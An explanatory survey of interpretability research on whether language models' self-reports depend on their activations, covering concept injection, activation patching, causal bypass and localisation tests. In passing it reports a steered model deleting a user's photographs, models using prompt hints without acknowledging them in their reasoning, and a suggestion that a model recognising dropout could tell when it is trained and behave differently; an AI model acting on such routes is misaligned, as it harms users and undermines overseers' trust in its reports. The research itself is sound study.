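# Testing whether AI reports depend on internal states or external inputs

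## What does it mean for a report to depend on something internal?

A self-report is a statement that a language model makes about its own state, reasoning, knowledge or behaviour. Chatbots often make them, for example when they explain why they recommended one product over another or say they are unsure of a date. It is an open question whether such statements carry any information about the machinery that produced them. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their own minds, so a model can fluently describe an inner state whether or not it has one. Experimenters therefore try to find out what causes a model to produce a given self-report.

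A model might output the sentence "I am thinking about bread" because something related to bread is active in its computation at that moment. It might also do so because the user mentioned a bakery a few lines earlier, or because training left it with a tendency to name common, concrete things when asked what it is thinking about.

A habit of speech is a plausible explanation for a model's report. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted concepts in the computation of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and asked it to name them. Of its 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". When told only to "Name a word", with nothing planted, the same model gave "apple" a probability of 97%. If the planted concept had been "apple", the model would often have been right by luck. Habits of speech can also be more elaborate. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does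 It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote it. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do but human poets often mention.

### From text to activations and back to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns text into output. Its context is all the text available to it when it computes the next token, including what it has already written.

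A forward pass is one run of the model's computation, from the context to the probabilities of the next token. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Components called attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

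The numbers computed along the way are the activations. "Internal state" means these, unless the text says otherwise.

The software then picks a token from the probabilities, with a setting called the temperature controlling how random the pick is. It adds the token to the context and runs the model again, so the model's own words return to it as text, in the same form as the user's. The software also stores some of the activations for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, so a researcher can alter the stored activations without changing the visible conversation.

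### Changing one cause at a time

As in any controlled experiment, researchers can separate the candidate causes by changing one, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the report changes.

Suppose a researcher asks a model many times what it is thinking about. In half the trials, the researcher puts a passage about a bakery before the question. In half the trials, chosen independently, the researcher adds to the model's activations a pattern that represents bread. The invented figures below show the share of trials in which the model answers "bread" under each of the four resulting conditions.

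| | No bakery passage | Bakery passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Bread pattern not added** | 5% | 45% |
| **Bread pattern added** | 25% | 65% |

Adding the pattern raises the share by 20 points and adding the passage raises it by 40, whether or not the other is present. The table therefore fits the formula share = 5 + 20s + 40p, where s is 1 if the researcher changed the state, p is 1 if the researcher changed the prompt, and each is 0 otherwise. A researcher who compared only the top left cell (neither change) with the bottom right (both changes) would see a 60-point rise but couldn't tell how much each change contributed.

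The remaining 5% is the model's behavior when the researcher has made neither change. Trained habit is the likely explanation, although the wording of the question may also contribute. Neither change can settle this, because neither alters the model's weights.

In this example, the state's effect is 20 points with any prompt, because the effects of the state and the prompt add. Real effects may not add, and then the size of the state's effect depends on which prompt the researcher used.

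Testing whether a report depends on an internal state requires measuring the report itself, not just behaviour in general, because a state can affect a model without showing up in what it reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an induced pain state that altered a model's behaviour and could be decoded at the point where its answer formed, yet reports of the state rarely exceeded those in matched controls.

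### Text and weights fix the activations

The bottom left cell of the table conceals a practical problem: the state has changed and the text has not. An ordinary user cannot bring that about. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the computation at a given layer as

r(i) = F(r(1), …, r(i−1), s(i); Θ)

A model's activation at each position depends on earlier activations, the current token and the weights. Those earlier activations depend on earlier tokens and the same weights, so the text and the weights together determine every activation. An unaltered model therefore has no mood that persists from one conversation to the next and no private store of information that could differ while the text stayed the same.

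Running the same prompt twice often gives different answers because the software picks different tokens, and from then on the contexts differ too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces further variation to servers that process many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The forward pass returns identical results for an identical batch, so a careful experimenter can remove this noise. Researchers can't use these rounding differences to vary a chosen internal state, and differences in token choice don't help much either.

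The activations also determine the input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for standard models with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts that produced the same activations, and they could reconstruct the exact input text from the activations.

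Nobody, then, can change the prompt and keep the whole internal state fixed. In the top right cell of the table, for example, a passage about a bakery alters the activations and very likely produces some bread-related activity by itself. Throughout the top row, the researcher adds no pattern, but the activations still differ between cells. "The state" in such an experiment therefore has to mean a particular feature of the activations, such as the strength of one pattern at one layer.

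The prompt and trained habit both act through the model's activations, so they are not alternatives to an internal cause, as the bread example first suggests. Every word a model outputs therefore depends on something internal. A report is grounded if it depends on the specific state it describes, meaning that the report would have been different if that state had been different.

A researcher can vary the state while keeping the text the same, either by intervening on the activations in the middle of the computation or by giving the same text to a model with different weights.

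### Concept injection and activation patching

Most interventions on self-reports use one of two tools. One is concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to a model's activations while leaving the text unchanged. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used it to test Anthropic's Claude models. At best, they detected and named the concept on about a fifth of trials.

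To get a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread." and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". This removes what the requests have in common. The remaining vector represents bread in the practical sense that adding enough of it makes the model start talking about bread. Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and added such vectors to the residual stream while the model processed the prompt.

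Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, give the operation as

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where h is the original activation, ‖h‖ its length, v a concept vector of length one and α the strength. In the three models they studied, the strengths that worked best were 3, 5 and 6. The added vector was therefore several times as long as the activation it joined, which is hardly a gentle nudge.

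States altered by injection may not resemble those in normal use. Mishra and colleagues proved that activations altered in this way almost surely match none that a prompt could produce. Even a vector built to force a match at one token position fails to keep it at the next. This result supports using injection to study self-reports, because the design needs to vary something the text cannot reproduce. It also means that the evidence comes from conditions a model never encounters outside the laboratory, a limitation that Lindsey acknowledges. However, the theorem concerns only exact matches, and a prompt might still produce a state that is similar in the ways that affect a report.

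Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with values from a real run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites some activations with the saved ones. If the model's output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten activations were related to which landmark the sentence is about. Repeating this layer by layer shows where in the model that information is.

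The choice of the two sentences determines what the experiment can detect. Both are in English and concern a landmark's location, so patching between them can't reveal the parts of the model that handle English or location. Saving activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would change the language but keep the landmark the same.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs them. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour requires both components A and B, restoring A alone does not bring it back, even though removing A alone breaks it.

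Researchers who study self-reports often combine injection and patching. Zou and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without an injection, then patched attention-head outputs from one run into the other. The injection creates a known difference in state, and patching shows which components carry that difference to the answer.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

Grounding is one of Lindsey's four conditions for calling a report introspective. A report can meet some of them and not others, so each needs an example.

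The description has to be accurate. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) documents that, after being asked to "generate a crazy sentence", models often reported that their temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was high when the experimenters had set it low.

**Grounding** requires that the description depend causally on the thing it describes. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is correct, but Lindsey uses this as an example of an ungrounded report because the model learned the phrase in training and did not inspect its architecture to produce it. Accuracy is easier to check than grounding, which is one reason to be careful with studies that measure only how often a model is right about itself. To test grounding, researchers need an intervention or some other way to find out what the model would have reported if the state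 had been different.

**Internality** requires that the causal route from state to report not run through the model's own output. Comșa and Shanahan told an older Gemini model that it had a temperature setting and asked whether the setting was high or low. With the temperature low, the model answered "relatively low", on the grounds that its recent responses had been consistent and focused. The answer was accurate and causally linked to the temperature, since temperature shapes the text and the model inferred its answer from the text. But anyone with the transcript could have made the same inference. Comșa and Shanahan accept the case as a minimal form of introspection, because their definition requires only an accurate description and a causal process linking it to the state. The case fails Lindsey's stricter definition. Both sides agree about what happened but disagree about what "introspection"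 should cover. The stricter definition is more useful for anyone who hopes to learn something from a self-report that the transcript does not already show.

An experimenter can ensure that a report depends on something internal by scoring only the start of the reply. Zou and colleagues scored only the first token, before the model had written any answer text from which it could infer that something was odd.

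**Metacognitive representation** requires a report to come from a representation of the state, not directly from the state itself. Lindsey imagines a researcher who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to output "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it say "love". This report is accurate, has an internal cause, and would have changed with the stimulation, but nothing in the model had represented the state before the word appeared. The same doubt would apply to "I am thinking about bread", even if a researcher had just injected the concept of bread.

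Lindsey addresses this by asking a question whose answer is not the injected word. If the model is asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, making it more likely to say "bread" does not by itself make it say "yes". Lindsey rightly regards this as indirect evidence, because an injection might also make a "yes" more likely without the model detecting anything. That would be a causal bypass, in which an intervention changes the report without the report depending on the state it describes.

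### What "internal" refers to

The four criteria were written with activations in mind, but much of the literature uses "internal" differently. Comșa and Shanahan use it for processes hidden from the user, and acknowledge in a footnote that the line between internal and external is blurry, even in humans. The word has at least three meanings in the literature, and they require different experiments.

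Some studies test whether a model's reports depend on its activations. These include concept-injection studies, tests of whether a model can tell an injected thought from text it was given, and experiments that compare altering the model's internal state with altering its prompt.

In other tests, "internal" refers to the model's weights. Researchers use this meaning when they ask whether a factual answer came from the prompt or from training, and in most comparisons between a model's predictions of its own behaviour and an outside observer's. For example, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, including a Gregor Samsa who is shopping for washing machines. Each character had randomly generated preferences over five attributes, which the training text never stated. In a separate conversation,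 they asked the model to state the preferences as numbers. Because the preferences were random, the model could not guess them from common sense, and because the conversation was new, it could not read them off its earlier choices.

Comparing two stages of the same training run changes the model while keeping the prompt fixed. At the earlier stage, the model's choices followed its assigned preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated preferences matched its choices poorly (0.25). At the later stage, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. Atkinson and colleagues call the accuracy of these reports, meaning how well they match the model's choices, faithfulness. They test for grounding separately, by checking whether the same parts of the network drive both the choices and the reports. In another 32 matched pairs of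 models, this overlap was larger in the models that reported accurately (0.34 against 0.08 on their similarity measure). The overlap is evidence of a shared cause, but less direct evidence than altering a preference and seeing the report change with it.

Finally, "internal" can refer to a model's own earlier words. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers ask whether that text reveals how the model reached its conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The model produces its written reasoning, but by the time it computes its answer, that reasoning is part of the context, where a researcher can edit it like any other text. Lindsey's internality criterion excludes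 any route from state to report that passes through the model's own written text, whereas tests of written reasoning check whether the model uses that route.

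## Can a model report a change to its activations when the text stays the same?

Since 2025, researchers have altered models' activations in several ways and asked them whether they noticed anything. The results conflict. One of Anthropic's models sometimes reports that a concept has been injected and names it. Other models fail to mention an injected state strong enough to make them delete a user's photographs.

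### Injected thoughts

Lindsey designed the experiment that most of the others build on. It uses 50 randomly selected words, including "dust", "secrecy", "xylophones" and "bread". Lindsey computed a concept vector for each word as in the earlier bread example, subtracting the average for 100 other words.

A researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model's reply, "Ok," is scripted. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the concept vector at every token from just before this question to the end of the model's answer. On control trials, Lindsey added nothing. The text is the same in both kinds of trial until the model begins its answer.

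Lindsey tested injection at layers throughout each model and at four strengths, with 50 trials for each combination. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (released in August 2025), injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers, with the vector multiplied by 2 or 4.

Another Claude model graded the answers. To succeed, the tested model had to answer coherently, claim to notice an injected thought, and name the injected concept or something close to it. It also had to make the claim no later than its first mention of the concept.

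The model must claim to detect an injection before it names the concept because of Lindsey's internality criterion. Once the word is in the answer, the model could infer the injection from its own text. In one of Lindsey's examples, the injected concept was "amphitheaters". The model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer to yes, which counts as a failure. When the claim comes first, the model has written nothing from which it could infer the injection, so the cause must lie in the activations. The grading was a little looser than this reasoning requires, because the grader was also told to accept answers that make the claim and name the concept together, such as "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the concept.

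Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best layer and strength. That is roughly ten successes in 50, which would fit a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%, and picking the best combination after the fact tends to inflate the rate. But a reworded question gave 18%, so the result is probably not a fluke. The new wording invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. This addressed the worry that the vector makes the model inclined to mention the concept, and that the model answers "yes" only because that is the easiest way to mention it.

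None of the publicly released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%. But some unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, detected and named injected concepts no more often than they raised false alarms.

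Even Opus 4.1 failed on most trials. It usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones dominated its answers or made them incoherent. With "ocean" injected, it once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept clearly affected the model's wording, but the model didn't report it correctly.

Lindsey also injected random vectors, which have no particular meaning. Opus 4.1 claimed to detect these in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. So a vector's direction matters as well as its size. But concept vectors with their signs reversed, which also have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. With both kinds of vector, the model named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", which Lindsey suspects it made up, so a model can apparently be right that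 something was injected but wrong about what it was.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

A model detects an injection if it reports that something has changed, and identifies it if it names the injected concept. Lindsey's success rate counts only trials in which the model did both, so it cannot show whether one depends on the other. Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and identification separately for 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50, in two large open models, Qwen3-235B (April 2025) and Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024). The percentages below exclude garbled and off-topic answers.

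| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Detection at the best layer** | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| **Correct identification at the best layer** | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| **False alarms without injection** | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The identification rates are not far below Lindsey's 20%. Detection is much more common than identification. In Qwen, detection peaks when the injection is at layer 30, and identification peaks when it is at layer 70.

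If a model partly detected the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "boat" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relationship. Qwen often guessed "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were also more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, and for Qwen this held even when the researchers excluded "apple".

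Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change the model's ability to detect an injection and its ability to identify the concept separately. In one experiment they replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept itself, for example "Bread." This raised Qwen's correct identifications at one layer from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest gain in detection at any layer was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%, and Qwen still never reported an injection when there was none. In another experiment they stopped the injection at the end of the question, before the model wrote its answer. Qwen detected the injection almost as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later half of its layers.

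The timing of Qwen's guesses also fits this account. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took longer, up to about 43 words on average for injections at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual, which they call "content-agnostic" detection, and that the vector's continued influence may later lead the model to produce the right word.

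One of their results fits poorly with the strongest version of this claim. When the injection was in layers 20 to 40, Qwen mentioned the concept about as often whether or not the injection continued into the answer. Some information about the concept must therefore have survived in the stored activations and influenced the answer. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an effect can persist without the model recognising it. That is fair, but it limits the claim to detection. The model still carries the content forward, even if its "yes" does not depend on that content.

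Lederman and Mahowald argue that this is still introspection, because the model detects something about its own processing even if it is wrong about the details. They compare it to an influential 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They read Nisbett and Wilson as claiming that people can sense that something unusual has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation of what it was.

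Their argument is persuasive for only part of the answer. In "Yes, I detect a thought about apples", the "yes" may be grounded, since the model would probably have said "no" without the injection, but "apples" is not, since the model would probably have said it whatever concept was injected. The argument also requires that the injection did not simply push the model towards "yes". With injections at many layers, the model said "yes" just as often when asked about another model, so Lederman and Mahowald rely on the layers where this did not happen.

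The researchers also found signs of detection in trials where the models said no. They converted activations from the middle layers directly into word probabilities, and "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more likely, relative to "no", than in control trials. The difference shrank in the last layers.

### Recognising dropout and noise

Adding a concept vector to a model's activations can put the concept's word into its answer without the model detecting the change. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using disturbances that have no meaning. Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average the same. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each activation. The researchers applied one or the other at every layer while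 a model read a single sentence, then asked the model a question with two possible answers.

The researchers tested eight open models, from Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, to Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, both from 2026. When shown two sentences and asked which one had been disturbed, every model reached about 80% accuracy or better, and most reached 100%. The models found it harder to judge whether a single sentence had been disturbed. With no disturbance, they said "yes" at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most said "yes" to dropout at least 66% of the time and to noise at least 95.9% of the time. The models could still answer easy comprehension questions at these strengths. The disturbances did not produce a similar rise in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

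Three models did worse at judging a single sentence, including Gemma4-31B, so a more recent release date does not guarantee a better result.

These rates are much higher than the 9 in 100 that Lindsey found with random vectors, but the tests differ in at least two ways. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer, while Lindsey added one vector at one layer. They also forced a choice between "yes" and "no", which makes a weak signal easier to detect but, judging by the 12.6%, also makes false alarms more likely.

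Fornasiere and colleagues then asked the models whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both kinds as the strength rose. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout". From the weakest disturbances to the strongest, its accuracy rose from 95.8% to 99.0% on dropout trials and from 4.4% to 14.5% on noise trials. Its average over both kinds rose from 50% to 57%, which is not much better than guessing. But when the researchers called the options "masking" and "jitter", the model lost most of its bias and was right on 86.7% of noise trials.

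They also tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern. This is a strong control, because if dropout merely nudged the model towards whichever label came first, some of these pairs should have shown the pattern too. The two Qwen models seem to connect a disturbance in their activations with words whose meaning they learned from text. Fornasiere and colleagues say they cannot fully explain how.

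What the models are detecting is less clear. Disturbing the activations for a sentence also damages the model's reading of it, so the model might answer "yes" only because the sentence seems odd. For most models, the researchers ruled out one simple version of this explanation, that a disturbed sentence just looks less probable. The answer matters in practice because some developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards, so a model that recognised dropout might be able to tell when it was being trained and behave differently.

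### Injected pain

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B from September 2024, could not report changes to their activations. Ferrara altered activations while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions and asked them whether their computation had changed. Their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

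The models' activations contained the information needed to report Ferrara's interventions. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, detected whether Ferrara had intervened, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Some of that information reached the output of Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial but stated less confidence in it when Ferrara had intervened.

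In November 2026, Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* applied the same approach to a more specific state. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Adding this direction to the activations made models more likely to choose actions such as deleting a user's photographs. Ferrara wanted to know whether models would report the state as well as act on it.

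The study used Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B. All three came out in 2024, more than two years before the study. Ferrara also ran the Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of additional weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the models from denying that they have feelings.

In each trial, the model read a neutral task and wrote an answer while Ferrara added the pain direction at every token. Ferrara then asked the model what, if anything, had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Ferrara used 120 tasks, three wordings of the question and four doses, from 0.3 to 1.5 times the typical length of an activation.

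Ferrara used several controls to avoid giving the models undeserved credit. In sham trials, Ferrara added nothing to the activations, to catch models that always report a change. In other trials, Ferrara added random directions, scaled to disrupt the model's output as much as the pain direction did, to catch models that react to any disruption.

A further control was necessary because the text did not really stay the same. The pain direction changed the answer the model wrote, and a model might read its own gloomy answer and infer the state from it. Ferrara therefore ran the same altered transcript through the model again with nothing added to the activations. What counts is the excess:

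excess = (share of reports naming pain with the state present) − (share naming pain from the text alone)

The 7B and 8B models named pain in only one of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In that combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials with the state present and in 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B, with and without its adapter, did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials.

In these trials, Ferrara reapplied the direction to the earlier conversation but not to the question or the report. A model might report the change more accurately while still in the state, so Ferrara also tested it with the direction applied throughout. But a model steered towards pain may report pain whatever it is asked about, so as a control, the same steered model judged the tone of a neutral passage that the prompt attributed to someone else.

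At about the dose that Tagliabue and colleagues used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of its reports. At the highest dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of the neutral passage. Only Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter named pain reliably more often in reports about itself than in judgements of the neutral passage, by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.9). This is weak evidence of a report, because it is one positive result among many comparisons and comes from a dose at which most reports were so degraded that Ferrara needed a second model to classify them.

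The models did not report the state, but it was still detectable and could affect behavior. A probe could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy at the point where the report began. Qwen2.5-32B without the adapter, when given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, deleted the photographs in 80.2% of trials when steered with the pain direction, 29.2% with the sadness direction and none without steering.

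The test could register a correct report, since adapters that Ferrara trained to name the injected state did so almost perfectly on new tasks. The training may have created this ability, so the result does not show that the original models had it in hidden form. When Ferrara trained such an adapter on six directions and tested it on five others, it named the new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials under the wording used in training, and Qwen's adapter always called sadness "pain".

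"Pain" may also be the wrong name for the state. When Ferrara added the direction to prompts ending in "I feel:", Llama often wrote words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "stupid", but never a word for physical pain. A model that noticed something like shame would have had no suitable option. This weakens the finding about identification more than the finding about detection, because the models rarely reported any change. In the one clear exception, at the highest dose and under one wording, Llama reported a change in 8 of 120 trials in which it did not do so from the text alone. It did not call the change pain, which is the pattern Lederman and Mahowald describe.

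Models did somewhat better with other emotions. In 6 of 20 comparisons with the direction kept on, they named sadness or fear more often in themselves than in the neutral passage, by 2 to 30 percentage points.

### Why the results differ, and what newer models add

Size and age are possible explanations. Ferrara's models are smaller than Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and probably much smaller than Opus 4.1. Age alone is a poor explanation, because Llama 3.1 405B is as old as the Llama model in the pain study, yet it detected nearly a third of injections at its best layer.

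The strength of the injection may also matter. Models usually did not report weak injections in Lindsey's experiment, and Ferrara's pain study stopped at 1.5 times the typical length of an activation. Using stronger injections would not be a simple fix, because the models' reports were already becoming incoherent at 1.5 when the direction stayed on.

Training may also suppress reports that a model could otherwise make. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that open models can also detect injected concepts, with moderate success and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Removing the activation directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by 53%. Adding a trained vector improved it by 75%, even for concepts not used in the training. Neither change raised false alarms much. These results may not generalise, since in the pain study the adapter that stopped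 Qwen from denying feelings did not lead it to name pain.

Some studies of newer models test only whether the model can identify an injected concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, including the claim that it had detected an injected thought, and looked at which word came next. With nothing injected, the most likely word was "elephant". When they injected a concept while the model read the question, the model named that concept in most trials.

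The content therefore persisted after the injection ended, as it did for some layers in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment. But the researchers had chosen vectors that, on average, make the model more likely to say a particular word, so it is less surprising that the model named the word than it would be with an arbitrary vector. The model did not say the word elsewhere in its answer, which suggests that the question helped prompt it.

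*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used a similar test on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, models that carry a running memory from one token to the next. The injected word was the most likely next word for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. In Mamba-3, for example, "lightning" rose from 18,967th place to first. Here too the evaluator had already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for the model, so the scores cannot show that either model would have noticed the injection. The evidence on noticing in models released in 2026 comes from Fornasiere and colleagues, who found that Qwen3.8-27B usually reported a strong disturbance and Gemma4-31B was less reliable.

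## Is the changed state read, or does the change push the answer directly?

When a researcher injects a concept and the model answers "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the injection probably caused the answer, but it is harder to establish how. The model may have registered something unusual in its activations and reported it. Or the added vector may have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, in which case it was right only because the researcher asked a question whose correct answer was yes.

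The second route is a causal bypass. Morris and Plunkett (2025) argued in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that the problem affects a broad set of tests in which researchers intervene on a model and check whether its report changes. Injecting "bread" can make a model talk about bread, so that "I am thinking about bread" is true without the model having inspected anything. Training a model to take risks may also teach it to say "I am risk-seeking", which it would keep saying even if it stopped favoring risk. A hint in the prompt may lead a model both to use the hint and to mention it, without the use causing the mention.

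All three reports are accurate and would pass a simple before-and-after comparison, because each appears only when the researcher makes the change. To show that a report is grounded, a researcher needs an intervention that could plausibly produce the right report only through the state.

Morris and Plunkett knew of only one test that effectively met this standard, the part of Lindsey's experiment that asks the model whether an injection occurred, since a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected. Asking the model to name the concept doesn't meet the standard, because the same vector could push it directly toward saying "bread". After a reader objected, they added a note that the detection question might not meet the standard either.

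### A bias towards "yes"

A vector can make the model answer "yes" without having anything to do with injections, because the answer depends on the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Suppose the gap is normally −4, which gives "yes" about a 2% chance against "no". An injection that adds 5 to the gap raises that chance to about 73%. If it adds 5 whatever the question, the model will be likely to say "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought, and also when asked whether the Earth is flat.

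To check whether injecting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer is no. If "yes" became just as common on those questions, the detection result would not be evidence that the model reads its changed state. That did not happen in the Claude models, so the finding held.

The same control gave the opposite result in a smaller model. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) showed Llama 3.1 8B a short sentence such as "The door opens slowly", injected a concept vector while the model read it, and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought in that sentence. Without an injection, the gap between "yes" and "no" was −3.96. The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19. Detection accuracy reached 97.3% after they adjusted for the model's usual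 preference for "no".

They then gave the model the same injections but asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The gap rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of 0.01. In later layers the injections made "yes" slightly less likely, equally for both kinds of question. Detection is therefore not needed to explain the shifts.

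The adjustment also makes the 97.3% look more impressive than it is. The gap rose by 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77, so even under the strongest injection it still favoured "no" on average.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that introspection may appear only in larger models, or that small models need stricter tests. But the bias also appears in larger models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, describes a similar result that Godet obtained with Mistral-22B. In the much larger Qwen3-235B, injections at many layers produced just as many "yes" answers to a question about another model, as the previous section described.

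A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post proposed a harder version of Lindsey's test, in which the question names a concept that the researcher has not injected. If the researcher injects bread and asks about injected thoughts of oceans, a model that only checks whether its activations represent oceans should answer "no". This test would detect a model that guesses from the content of its activations, but not a general push towards "yes", so researchers would have to run it alongside Lindsey's control.

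### Asking which sentence changed

Hahami and colleagues' remedy was to replace yes-or-no questions with a localisation task. The model reads ten numbered sentences, the researchers inject a vector into one of them, and the model has to say which. They run the trial ten times with the same sentences and vector, injecting it into a different sentence each time.

A push towards "yes" can't help here because "yes" is not one of the answers, and a push towards a particular number helps little, since a model that always answers "3" is right once in ten trials. To do well, the model has to change its answer when the injection moves.

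Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that had failed the yes-or-no control, chose the right sentence in up to 88% of trials. In a second task, it had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and it was right in up to 83% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The 88% is the best result from 77 combinations of layer and strength, so it somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, but neighbouring settings gave 76% and 65%, still far above chance.

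Both abilities disappeared when the injection came later in the network, and localisation was at or below chance from layer 11 onwards. Hahami and colleagues traced this to the number of layers the model needs to form an answer. With an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention most towards the altered sentence, but the right answer developed slowly over later layers. In a version with five sentences, where chance is 20%, they converted the activations at successive layers directly into answers and found 28% accuracy at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection at layer 20 of a 32-layer model leaves few layers for the answer to develop, and the disturbance also fades as it passes through them.

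Hahami and colleagues prefilled the start of the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the score measures whether the model can locate an injection. It doesn't measure whether the model would have noticed one, which was part of what Lindsey tested.

Localisation does not exclude another bypass. If a large vector draws attention to one sentence, that sentence's number might become a more likely answer to any question that asks for a number. Hahami and colleagues did not run the equivalent of Lindsey's control, which would be to ask which sentence is the most cheerful and check whether the answer shifts towards the altered sentence.

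### Ten positions and the option of "none"

Zou and colleagues' experiment, published in September 2026, tests detection and localisation together. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers either add a concept vector at one of them or do nothing. The model must answer with the label of the altered word or with "none". Because the options include "none" as well as the ten labels, the model can miss an injection, attribute it to the wrong word or report one that never happened.

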